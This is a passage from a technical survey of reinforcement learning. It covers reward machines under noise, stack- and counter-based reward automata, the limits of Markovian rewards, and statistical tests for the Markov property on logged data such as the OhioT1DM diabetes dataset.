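This procedure converges to a machine with the correct expected rewards, and so to an optimal policy, if we also assume that the range of one noisy reward never contains the whole range of another with a different average. For example, if one event gives a reward between 0 and 1 and another gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2, every reward from the second could also have come from the first, so the learner may wrongly treat the two events as the same.

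Corazza and colleagues tested the method on a mining task and a farming task, running each ten times. It learned the optimal policy in both, while a learner designed for noise-free rewards kept building larger machines until it ran out of time. An alternative that repeats each contradicting history and averages the rewards was slower in the mining task. It got stuck in the farming task because it could rarely reproduce the same history five times. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

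The agent may also misread events. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), only 2 of the 108 cells in a 12×9 office grid have coffee. Because the robot is so rarely at a coffee cell, a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee, is right only about 65% of the time when it reports coffee. The paper's agent keeps a probability for each machine state and learns a new machine when these probabilities too often disagree with how episodes end.

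The method solved the coffee task even when the sensor's reports of coffee were right only 80% of the time. An agent with a recurrent neural network and no machine never solved it consistently, even with perfect sensors. But errors accumulate over longer tasks. Five detections that are each 80% reliable are all correct only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At that reliability, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five.

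### Rewards that require counting

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't count without limit. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of a reward for taking some number of steps to the left and then the same number to the right. Any finite automaton fails once the number of left steps is large enough. If episodes last at most 20 steps, an automaton that counts to 10 is enough, but longer episodes need a larger one.

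*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the reward machine, which is a list that the machine can change only at the top. In the paper's main example, the agent must find a treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same route. The machine puts each outward move on the stack. On the way back, the top entry shows which move to reverse next, and the machine removes that entry once the agent has reversed the move.

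The product now pairs each cell and machine state with the contents of the stack, and with four directions there are about 1.4 million possible stacks of up to ten moves. A policy that uses only the top entry has to distinguish just five cases, the four directions and an empty stack, and this is enough in the maze. In the experiments, Q-learning with the top entry solved mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells, but with the full stack it solved only the smallest.

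For other tasks, the top entry may not be enough. Varricchione and colleagues prove that the top k entries suffice if all product states with the same cell, machine state and top k entries also have the same value and optimal actions. A designer can check this condition by limiting the stack's height and solving the resulting finite MDP. The condition is stricter than necessary, because states can differ in value and still have the same optimal actions. In the maze, for example, a longer way home lowers the discounted value without changing the best move.

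The machines in *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) use counters instead of a stack. With two or more counters, they can in principle express any rule a computer can check, which a machine with a single stack can't. But to store a route, they have to encode the whole path as one number, which grows exponentially with the path's length. In the maze experiments, Q-learning with counters solved only the 5×5 maze, partly because updating such large numbers used up the time limit. Counters are better suited to simpler tallies. In a task where the agent had to observe one event as many times as it had observed another, the best agent with counters did about as well as the best agent with a stack.

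## Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

A reward machine repairs an existing reward rule. But often the designer has only a goal, and must find per-step rewards, defined on the given state, that lead an agent to it. For some goals no such rewards exist, even if the agent sees the full state and the dynamics are Markovian.

Suppose a plant alternates between day and night shifts and has two pumps. To spread the wear, the manager wants one pump to run by day and the other by night, but doesn't care which is which. The state is the current shift, and the choice of pump doesn't affect which shift comes next. No reward that depends only on the current shift and pump can express this goal.

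This conflicts with the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

### What it means to express a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways to define a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, each of which must be better than every other policy
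- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories, such as "reach the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty"

A reward function expresses the task if the expected returns from the start state rank the policies as required. For tasks that rank trajectories, the discounted sums of rewards must give the required ranking. The reward may depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. The policies are deterministic and memoryless. In the strict version of the first definition, all acceptable policies must also have equal expected returns from the start state.

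Any single policy of this type is optimal under some reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, construct one that gives +1 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other action. Another policy then does equally well only if it differs solely in states the agent never reaches. Abel and colleagues point out that no reward can separate such policies, so a task that accepts only one of them is inexpressible. To write the +1/−1 reward, the designer also has to know the right action in every state, which is usually what the agent is supposed to learn.

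Abel and colleagues prove that for each of the three definitions, there are tasks and environments for which no Markovian reward works.

### Always moving in the same direction

In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but it doesn't matter which. The state is the agent's cell, and the four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down.

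Suppose some reward made these four policies better than all others. If "always left" were not optimal from every cell, changing its move in one suitable cell would give a policy at least as good from the start, because the grid is an MDP. The new policy would not keep to one direction, so an unacceptable policy would match or beat an acceptable one. All four policies must therefore be optimal from every cell. But then every direction is optimal in every cell, so a policy that mixes directions is optimal too.

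### The exclusive-or case

The pump problem has the same structure as another of their examples, named after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Let V(ij) be the expected return from running pump i by day and pump j by night. Let D and N be the discounted numbers of day and night shifts. If the first shift is by day and γ = 0.9, D is about 5.26 and N about 4.74. The pumps don't affect the shifts, so D and N are the same for every policy:

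V(ij) = D · r(day, i) + N · r(night, j)

Adding the values of the two mixed policies gives

V(12) + V(21) = D[r(day, 1) + r(day, 2)] + N[r(night, 1) + r(night, 2)] = V(11) + V(22)

If both mixed policies were better than both uniform ones, the left side would be larger than the right. For example, if V(12) and V(21) are both 10, then V(11) and V(22) average 10, so at least one of them is 10 or more.

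Abel and colleagues note that no choice of transitions or discount factor makes this task expressible. The argument from the grid applies here because policies 12 and 21 differ in both states, so changing either one in a single state gives an unacceptable policy.

### A test that finds a reward or rules one out

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It uses linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Its inputs are the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor, start state and task. For a set of acceptable policies, the steps are:

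1. List the neighbours, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. For each acceptable policy and each neighbour, compute ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. Its value is then ∑ ρ(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in the unknown rewards.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value and every neighbour's value to be at least ε lower.
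4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, return them. Otherwise, report that no reward works.

In practice, the rewards also need a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, because multiplying them all by ten multiplies ε by ten.

Checking the neighbours is enough because a series of single-state changes can turn any policy into an optimal one without lowering its value at any step. A policy that starts outside the acceptable set must pass through a neighbour to get in, so its value can't be higher than that neighbour's. On a 5×5 grid, the four "same direction" policies have 300 neighbours, out of about 10¹⁵ policies in total.

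In the pump problem, the neighbours are 11 and 22. The program requires both to be worth at least ε less than the mixed policies, but the two pairs have the same total value. The largest possible ε is therefore 0, and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

For orderings, the program has one constraint for each ranked pair. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task as the designer lists it, although a complete ordering of policies can be exponentially long. This result also requires that rewards can take any value. If they are restricted to a finite set of values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard.

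The test requires a finite environment with known transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who has narrowed the environment down to a few candidates with the same states and actions can combine the constraints from every candidate in one program.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" tests how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. Most environments had four states and three actions, which allows 81 deterministic policies. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The fraction of expressible sets was higher when acceptable policies could differ in value, and it fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real goals aren't random sets of policies, so these fractions don't estimate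 how often a designer will run into the problem.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, mostly require a reward to rank all memoryless policies correctly, including random ones. They argue that training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces.

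Their first result concerns **multi-objective tasks**. Suppose a drone makes one delivery per step, to the east or west side of a town, and the designer wants the worse-served side to do as well as possible. If the drone goes east with probability p and γ = 0.9, the expected returns for the two sides are 10p and 10(1 − p). The smaller of these is highest at p = 1/2, where both are 5. The expected return from any single reward is linear in p, so it can't be highest only at 1/2. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can express a combination of objectives only if that combination ranks policies the same way as a weighted sum of the objectives. This rules out most hard constraints and strict priorities.

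For **risk-sensitive tasks**, Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. Economists model such preferences with a utility function that flattens out as the return grows, such as the square root. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5, no adjustment to the per-step rewards can make the new return equal this utility. Under that condition, if two reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory the same way, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, so the agent's attitude to risk is unchanged.

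The proof covers all sequences of states and actions, including ones that can't occur in a given environment. If only one route leads to each state, the state determines the history, and a suitable reward can exist.

**Modal tasks** depend on what the agent could do, as in "always be able to return to the start". In a known building, the designer can list the rooms from which a robot can't get back and penalise entering them. If someone locks a door, the list may be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in a single environment, but that no single reward works in every environment unless the modal part makes no real difference. They consider this a serious limitation because reinforcement learning is meant for environments the designer doesn't know in detail. The limitation matters less if the designer has an accurate simulator and will deploy the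 agent in the same conditions.

### Enlarging the state

A simple repair for the pump problem is to add to the state which pump ran in the last shift. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for switching pumps. On the grid, the state can include the previous move, and the designer can reward repeating it. Reward machines enlarge the state in the same way.

For risk, the agent can keep track of what it has earned so far. Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a quantity called stock to the state:

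cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁) / γ

where rₜ₊₁ is the reward that arrives with the next state. Without discounting, and starting from zero, the stock is the running total of rewards. A designer who wants to maximise the expected square root of the final total can then pay the increase in the square root at each step. Going from 0 to 4 pays 2, and going from 4 to 9 pays 1. These payments add up to the square root of the final total, and each depends only on the stock before and after the step.

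Pires and colleagues show that policies based on the state and stock alone are optimal for many risk objectives, including the average over the worst outcomes. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) extends the approach to more general discounting. The drawback is a larger state, since the stock can take many values.

Some goals cannot be expressed as a reward, however much memory the state includes, because an expected sum of rewards is an average over complete histories, each with a fixed score. Suppose the drone's operator tosses a coin once, then sends the drone always east or always west. Under any reward, the value of this plan is the average of the values of "always east" and "always west", so it cannot exceed both. But the designer's measure gives each of those policies 0, because one side gets nothing, and the coin toss 5, because both sides have an expected return of 5. No enlarged state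 can reproduce that ranking. Remembering past deliveries could still help the drone alternate between the two sides, which may be all the designer needs.

Memory doesn't help with modal tasks either, because what the reward lacks is information about the building, not about the robot's past.

### What the reward hypothesis assumes

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals a Markovian reward can express. They assume that a goal is a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, and that one policy is better than another if, from some time onward, the designer always prefers the histories it produces. They then prove that a Markovian reward can represent the preference exactly when it satisfies five axioms:

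- **Completeness:** the designer can compare any two options, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
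- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same transition t before two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The fifth, given here in terms of utilities, leads to a Bellman-like equation for the utility of a history h that follows transition t:

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

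The discount factor may differ between transitions, which makes this reward more flexible than the one in Abel and colleagues' theorem.

The manager's preference about the pumps violates the fifth axiom, under which an earlier event can weaken or erase a later preference but can't reverse it. The manager prefers pump 2 at night if pump 1 ran by day, and pump 1 if pump 2 ran by day. The drone goal violates independence, because the designer is indifferent between "always east" and "always west" but prefers a coin toss between them to either. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on expected rewards can violate both independence and continuity.

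Bowling and colleagues' theorem is therefore compatible with the counterexamples. The disagreement is about whether a goal that violates an axiom is reasonable. The manager's goal clearly is, and they allow for such cases by letting the designer define preferences over a richer set of observations than the agent receives. They present their result, most recently in a December 2026 revision, as a statement of when the hypothesis holds, not as a proof that it is true.

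### Giving up an axiom

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose outcomes have no common scale or cannot be ranked against each other. It recommends being open to other ways of describing goals.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity assumption to model outcomes so bad that no benefit can compensate for them. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 1 and an injury carries a penalty of 1,000,000. An agent will accept an extra one-in-two-million chance of injury for one more delivery, since the expected penalty is only 0.5. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never to zero. The paper proves that such preferences need a reward with two components, which the agent compares in order, first safety and then everything else. If almost every action changes the risk slightly,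 though, the second component will rarely affect the agent's choice unless the designer treats small differences in risk as ties.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead lets preferences depend on a summary of the past that changes at each step. It still requires consistency, meaning that if one plan will be at least as good as another whatever happens next, it must be at least as good now.

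Greater expressive power can make a goal harder to optimise. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways to specify an objective. Reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express a task that the other two can't. The researchers suspect that the most expressive options are generally intractable to optimise, and advise practitioners to choose according to the task.

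Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences whose meaning is a ranking of policies, so two different rewards can mean the same thing. They restate the 2021 theorem as a claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markovian reward can express. This is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies. They consider it an open question which axioms a goal should have to satisfy.

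## Testing logged data for the Markov property

When nobody knows which past events matter, the main evidence about a proposed state is a log of what the agent observed and did. A statistical test can check whether earlier entries in the log improve the forecast of the next observation. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to refute, is the Markov property itself:

oₜ₊₁ ⊥ (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) | oₜ, aₜ

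Here ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". The next observation includes the reward. The test reduces the log to one number that tends to be large when the hypothesis is false. The p-value is the probability of a number at least that large if the hypothesis is true. The analyst rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below a significance level such as 0.05. The test's power is the probability that it rejects a false hypothesis.

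### Why ordinary independence tests do not fit

Suppose a temperature reading follows yₜ₊₁ = 0.8yₜ + εₜ₊₁, where ε is independent noise and the readings have variance 1. The process is Markovian, but readings two steps apart have a correlation of 0.64, so a test of plain independence between past and future would reject independence. Such tests often set their threshold by shuffling one of the variables. That doesn't work for testing the Markov property, because shuffling the earlier readings would also break their link to the current reading, which the property allows.

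When there are few possible observations and actions, the analyst can group the log entries by current pair and look within each group for dependence on earlier entries. With continuous readings, hardly any two entries share the same pair. Some conditional independence tests can handle continuous variables, but Shi and colleagues point out that those available in 2020 assumed independent observations. Consecutive readings are not independent, and a thousand hourly temperatures from one room contain less information than one temperature from each of a thousand rooms. A test that treats the hourly readings as independent can reject the Markov property too often.

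### Forward and backward prediction

Shi and colleagues' test, Forward-Backward Learning, trains two predictors. The forward predictor forecasts the next observation from the current observation and action. The backward predictor reconstructs the previous observation and action from the current ones. Under the Markov property, the two predictors' errors, called residuals, are unrelated, so their product averages to zero.

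In the temperature example, the forward residual is the fresh noise ε, which is unrelated to anything earlier. If each reading instead depends on the one two steps before it, yₜ₊₁ = 0.8yₜ₋₁ + εₜ₊₁, the current reading doesn't help predict either the next reading or the previous one. The residuals are then the readings themselves, and their product averages 0.8.

Residuals of the raw readings would reveal only effects on the average. Suppose the past determines whether the next reading is ±1 or ±3, with a random sign. The average is 0 either way, but the cosine of the reading is 0.54 in the first case and −0.99 in the second. The test therefore applies cosine and sine waves of many random frequencies to the observations. The expression exp(iμ·o) combines the cosine and sine of μ·o in one complex number. Its expected value given the present pair xₜ = (oₜ, aₜ) is the conditional characteristic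 function:

φ(μ | x) = E[ exp(iμ·oₜ₊₁) | xₜ = x ]

Its values at all frequencies μ determine the entire distribution of the next observation. The backward predictor estimates a similar function, ψ(ν | x), for the previous pair. For one pair of frequencies, the test computes the average over the log of

[ exp(iμ·oₜ₊ₘ₊₁) − φ(μ | xₜ₊ₘ) ] · [ exp(iν·xₜ₋₁) − ψ(ν | xₜ) ]

Increasing m widens the gap between past and future. If each reading depends only on the one three steps before it, the products average zero at m = 0, and the dependence appears at m = 1.

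### Why one correct predictor is enough

If the forward predictor is right, its residual averages zero whatever happened earlier, so its product with any function of the earlier history also averages zero. The same argument works in reversed time if the backward predictor is right. Only one of the two predictors therefore has to be right, a property statisticians call double robustness.

Using both predictors also reduces the test's error when both are slightly wrong. In the first temperature example, the correct coefficient is 0.8 in both directions. If both predictors use 0.7, each residual contains 0.1yₜ, and the product of the residuals averages 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With the same forward predictor but no backward predictor, the product would average 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. With 1,000 readings, 0.08 is about four standard errors and would probably cause a false rejection, whereas 0.01 is less than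 one standard error. Because the errors multiply, each predictor's typical error only has to shrink faster than N^(−1/4), where N is the number of logged steps. Flexible machine-learning methods can often achieve that. Shi and colleagues use random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

A flexible predictor partly memorises its training data, so its residuals on those data are misleadingly small. The test therefore uses cross-fitting. It splits the trajectories into three groups, trains the predictors on two, computes residuals on the third, and repeats this until each group has been held out once.

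In their experiments, Shi and colleagues used 100 random pairs of frequencies and nine values of m. Each average has a real and an imaginary part, which makes 1,800 numbers. The test statistic is the largest of these in absolute value, after scaling for the number of terms. With so many numbers, the largest is big by chance even when the data come from a true MDP. If all 1,800 were independent with a standard error of 1, the largest would exceed about 4.2 in 5% of such logs. They are correlated, so the test uses a bootstrap to set the threshold. It estimates their covariances, draws many random Gaussian vectors with those covariances, and finds the value that the largest absolute entry exceeds in 5% of the draws.

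### What the test assumes

The test's false-rejection rate approaches the significance level as the number of trajectories or their length grows. The proof requires a fixed behaviour policy that chooses each action from the current observation alone.

To see what can go wrong otherwise, suppose a controller sets a heater according to the temperature two hours ago. The room may be Markovian, but the heater's next setting now carries information about an earlier temperature that the current reading doesn't. If the forward predictor slightly underestimates the heater's effect, its residual contains some of that setting and therefore correlates with the earlier temperature. The backward predictor can't remove the correlation because it doesn't use the later setting. Double robustness is lost, and the test may reject a true MDP. (A behaviour policy can also hide a real violation from every test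 of the same log.)

The other assumptions are:

- **The observations have the same distribution at every step.** One backward predictor then works for the whole log. Shi and colleagues show that the test can tolerate a start-up phase if the process settles down.
- **Long trajectories forget their starting point exponentially fast.** Otherwise a few long runs may contain too little independent information. A log of many short trajectories doesn't need this condition.
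- **Both predictors are accurate enough.** If they aren't, their errors can look like a violation.
- **The trajectories are independent copies of one process.** If patients differ in how they respond to insulin, earlier readings help identify the patient, and the test may reject even if each patient's own process is Markovian.

### Choosing how many steps to stack

To find the order of a process, the analyst stacks the last k observations, with the actions between them, into one state and tests whether the stacked process is Markovian. The analyst starts at k = 1, increases k by one after each rejection, and stops at the first k that the test does not reject. If the test rejects every k up to a limit such as 10, Shi and colleagues conclude that the process is a POMDP. It would be safer only to suspect a POMDP, because an order-11 process, a regular decision process with a lasting cue, or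 an environment that changes over time could produce the same rejections.

The first experiment simulated diabetes patients whose blood glucose depended on the last four hours of glucose, meals, exercise and insulin. Each simulation had 10, 15 or 20 patients, with 1,344 hourly readings per patient. Across 500 simulations, the test in almost all cases wrongly rejected windows of four or more hours about as often as the significance level allows. Its power to reject shorter windows rose with the number of patients. In almost every case, policies that used the selected order did about as well as, or better than, policies that used any fixed order from 1 to 10.

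### The OhioT1DM data

OhioT1DM is a public dataset that follows six people with type 1 diabetes for eight weeks. Shi and colleagues took the hourly average glucose, carbohydrate intake and exercise intensity as the observation and the insulin dose as the action. The reward was 0 if the next hour's glucose was between 80 and 140 and negative otherwise. They tested the hypothesis that the process was Markov of order k, and the p-values for k = 1 to 4 were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. At a significance level of 0.01, they rejected orders 1 to 3 and therefore chose order 4.

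To see whether the order k mattered for treatment, they learned a policy for each k from three patients, estimated its value on the other three, and averaged the estimates over all 20 possible splits. In *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2023) later reran the random-forest test on these data and got slightly different p-values. They also ran a version of the test that uses neural networks.

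| k | p-value, random forests (rerun) | p-value, neural networks | Estimated value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −90.82 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −57.53 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | −63.77 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.240 | −52.57 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.243 | −56.23 |
| 6 | 0.092 | 0.421 | −60.05 |
| 7 | 0.066 | 0.436 | −63.70 |
| 8 | 0.069 | 0.485 | −54.85 |
| 9 | 0.091 | 0.360 | −65.08 |
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.338 | −59.59 |

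Both versions select order 4 at a significance level of 0.05, and order 4 also has the best estimated value. At a level of 0.1, though, the random-forest version would continue to order 10, and at 0.01 the neural-network version would stop at order 3 or earlier. The patients also chose their own insulin doses and presumably remembered earlier ones, which breaks the condition on the behaviour policy when the window is short.

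The estimated values are stronger evidence against k = 1 than for k = 4. From k = 2 onwards, they vary between about −53 and −65 with no clear trend, and they have no standard errors. The estimate for k = 1 is far worse, at −90.82, but it may also be inaccurate because the estimation method bootstraps on a one-hour state that probably isn't Markovian.

### The Tiger problem

In the Tiger problem, a standard POMDP, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can listen, for a reward of −1 in some versions, or open a door, for a reward of 10 if the door is safe and −100 if it isn't. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, listening indicated the correct door 70% of the time. The agent listened for 20 steps and then opened a door at random.

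As with the flashing lamp in the T-maze, the latest sound alone is not a Markovian state. If the last two sounds both came from the left, the next one will come from the left with probability 0.64. If the last came from the left but the one before it from the right, the probability is 0.50.

At a significance level of 0.1, the test rejected the Markov assumption well over half the time in almost all combinations of window length (1 to 10 steps) and number of trajectories (50, 100 or 200). *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) reports that at the 0.05 level, the rejection rate was close to 1 with at least 100 trajectories and windows of up to seven steps. Adding the tiger's true location to the observation made the process Markovian, and the test then rejected about as rarely as it should.

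Power fell as the window grew. After several sounds the agent is usually fairly sure where the tiger is, so one more sound rarely changes the forecast much. This makes it difficult to identify a POMDP by rejecting every k, because the procedure reports a finite order if even one test fails to reject. If ten independent tests each had a power of 0.9, all ten would reject only 35% of the time. Tests on the same log aren't independent, so the actual figure will differ.

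### Stopping too early or too late

Failure to reject does not prove that a state is Markovian. With little data, the test often misses violations, and the procedure then stops at a window that is too short. *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (Ye, Zhu and Zhu, 2024) reports simulations of a six-dimensional process of order 2. Shi and colleagues' procedure chose order 1 in 91% of runs with six trajectories of 450 steps, and order 4 in 99% of runs with twelve trajectories. In a three-dimensional version, it chose the correct order in about 99% of runs.

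Zhou and colleagues also found that the random-forest test can reject too often. At the 5% significance level, in one simulated three-dimensional series of order 3, it rejected the true order in 42% of runs with 500 steps and 93% of runs with 1,500. False rejections would become more common with more data if the predictors' bias shrank more slowly than the standard error.

Their own version replaces the random forests with mixture density networks, neural networks that learn the whole distribution of the next or previous observation. The test draws samples from these distributions and averages the waves over them. It can work with a single long series by training on earlier stretches and computing residuals on later ones. On the same simulated series, it rejected the true order in 4% to 6% of runs. With 500 steps, it rejected order 2, which is too short, in 26% of runs, compared with 51%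 for the random forests. With 1,500 steps, it rejected order 2 in 99% of runs. So on a short log, the better-calibrated test will often accept a window that omits relevant history.

Even a perfectly calibrated test rejects the true order 5% of the time at the 5% level, however much data there is. Ye and colleagues avoid this by comparing the estimated violations at successive orders. Let R(k) be the size of the violation that remains after stacking k steps. It is positive below the true order and zero from there on. They compute

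[ R(k)³ + c ] / [ R(k − 1)³ + c ]

where c is a small positive number. At the true order the numerator is close to c and the ratio is close to 0. Beyond it, both parts are close to c and the ratio is close to 1. The method chooses the largest k with a ratio of at most 0.5.

In the simulations of the order-2 process, the method was right in at least 98% of runs, but its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% when the dependence on the second step was weak. It assumes that the true order is finite and below a limit, so it can't identify processes for which no window is long enough.

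On an expanded OhioT1DM dataset with 12 patients, the method chose order 2, so the evidence for a four-hour window is weaker than the original result suggests. Every method still rejected a one-hour window. Graded scores such as Mysore's measure the size of a violation on a common scale, which none of these tests is designed to do.

### Violations that the tests miss

Suppose a sign shows red or green, and the agent flips a coin to choose between two buttons. One button makes the next colour the same as the colour before the current one, and the other makes it the opposite. Given the button, the earlier colour determines the next one. But the relationship is positive for one button and negative for the other, so the products of residuals average to zero at every gap, and Forward-Backward Learning has no power to detect the dependence.

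Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test shares this weakness. As a remedy, they describe multiplying the two residuals by a third wave that depends on the observations in between. This version can detect any violation in principle, but it takes more computation and had less power in their experiments. With only two buttons, the analyst can simply examine the log entries for each button separately.

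Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove a more fundamental limit that applies when the conditioning variable is continuous. If a test has a false-rejection rate of at most 5% for every distribution that satisfies conditional independence, then it has a power of at most 5% against every distribution that violates it. Such a test does no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

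The Markov property is hard to test on continuous variables because they can hold unlimited information. The distant decimals of today's temperature could, in principle, encode yesterday's temperature exactly. The current reading would then be a complete state, but no predictor trained on a finite log could decode yesterday's temperature from it, so the log would appear to violate the Markov property. Shah and Peters' theorem is about independent samples, so it doesn't apply directly to a single long log, but the same difficulty arises there.

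A useful test must therefore rule out some distributions in advance. Shi and colleagues do this by assuming that the predictors are accurate enough, so a rejection means that either the state is inadequate or the predictors are too inaccurate. To check the predictors, the analyst can fit a Markovian model to the log, simulate new logs of the same size from it, and run the test on those. If the test often rejects the Markov property in the simulated logs, a rejection in the real log is only weak evidence that the state is inadequate. Ye and colleagues did a similar check with an order-2 linear model fitted to the OhioT1DM data. Their method recovered order 2 in 73% of simulated logs with six trajectories and in all simulated logs with twelve.

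### Telling change over time from dependence on history

A Markov test can also reject the Markov property because the environment changed partway through the log. Suppose the delivery robot slips on 10% of its moves in the first half of the log, when the floor is dry, and on 50% in the second half, when the floor is wet. In the combined log, the next move slips 43% of the time after a slip and 24% of the time after a normal move. This difference arises only because a move that follows a slip is more likely to come from the second half.

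*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for such changes. For every candidate time, the test estimates the optimal action values separately from the data before and after it. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two estimates, with less weight on times near either end of the log, and a bootstrap sets the threshold. The test looks for changes in the optimal values, so it can ignore changes in the behaviour policy that don't affect what the agent should do. The procedure also finds the most recent change, so the analyst can train on the data after it.

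They applied it to a study in which medical interns received text messages encouraging physical activity. In some specialties, allowing for changes over time led to policies worth about 100 extra steps per intern per day.

Their test allows the transitions to change but assumes they are Markovian at each step. Forward-Backward Learning assumes the transitions stay the same and tests whether they are Markovian. Either test could therefore reject because its own assumption is false.

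The analyst can run the Markov test within short periods to tell whether rejections come from a change over time or from dependence on history. If the rejections disappear, a change over time is the likely explanation, and adding the date to the state may restore the Markov property. But a short period contains less data, which can also make rejections disappear, so the analyst should compare the results with those from equally large samples of short stretches from across the whole log. If the test still rejects within short periods, the process probably depends on its history.

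Other tests relax some of these assumptions. *Nonparametric Tests of Conditional Independence for Time Series* (Song and Wei, 2021) allows observations to depend on one another. *The Dynamic Generalized Covariance Measure for Conditional Independence Testing* (Wieck-Sosa, Haddad and Ramdas, 2025) handles a single run of a process that changes over time. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) tests whether the response to a given context and treatment stays the same. It can also look for changes between episodes of an MDP by treating each whole episode as one step.

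The effects of time and history are sometimes nearly impossible to separate. Li and colleagues suggest that interns may respond less to messages the longer they receive them. If every intern gets messages at the same rate, the number of past messages rises with the week of the study, and the analyst can't tell from the log which one matters. If the app sends messages at random, the analyst can compare interns in the same week who have received different numbers of messages. A difference in their responses would suggest that message history matters, and the state should then include the number of messages received.

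## Scoring violations by prediction error

The tests in the previous section are used to decide whether to reject the Markov property, but a practitioner may also want to know how much history matters. The simplest way to measure this is to train one model to predict the next observation from the current observation and action, train a second that also uses earlier observations and actions, and compare their errors on held-out data. If the Markov property holds and the first model is good, adding the history doesn't reduce the error.

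### Comparing errors with and without the past

The held-out data should come from the end of the log. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns that when training entries come later than test entries, knowledge of the future can leak into the model and bias its test error. With a random split, the analyst would test the model's forecast for three o'clock after training it on readings from a minute before and a minute after.

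Economists have made this kind of comparison since 1969, when Clive Granger proposed it for pairs of time series. A series X "Granger-causes" a series Y if X's past improves the forecast of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009) defines the usual measure as the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances. If the error variance is 0.50 without X's past and 0.29 with it, the measure is ln(0.50/0.29) ≈ 0.54. The paper proves that for Gaussian data this measure is exactly twice the transfer entropy, which is the amount of information X's past adds about Y's next value.

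To check the Markov property, the analyst gives the first model only the current observation and action, and gives the second model older entries as well. The older entries can improve the forecast without causing anything. An earlier position of the sliding puck reveals its velocity but has no effect on where the puck goes next.

Comparing squared errors detects only some violations. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, point out that the comparison tests whether the extra variables change the expected value of the outcome, not its whole distribution. In the earlier example, the past determines only the size of the next reading and not its sign, so the best forecast is always 0 and the two errors are equal.

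Small differences in held-out error are also hard to interpret. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020) notes that when the extra variables are useless, the noise from estimating their coefficients raises the larger model's held-out error. Lundborg and colleagues add that the standard large-sample approximation for the difference in errors fails when the true difference is zero, so an ordinary confidence interval is unreliable in that case.

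### The Markov Violation Score

Mysore's Markov Violation Score (MVS) turns the comparison into a number between 0 and 1. The steps are:

1. Train a random forest of 200 decision trees to predict oₜ₊₁ from oₜ and aₜ.
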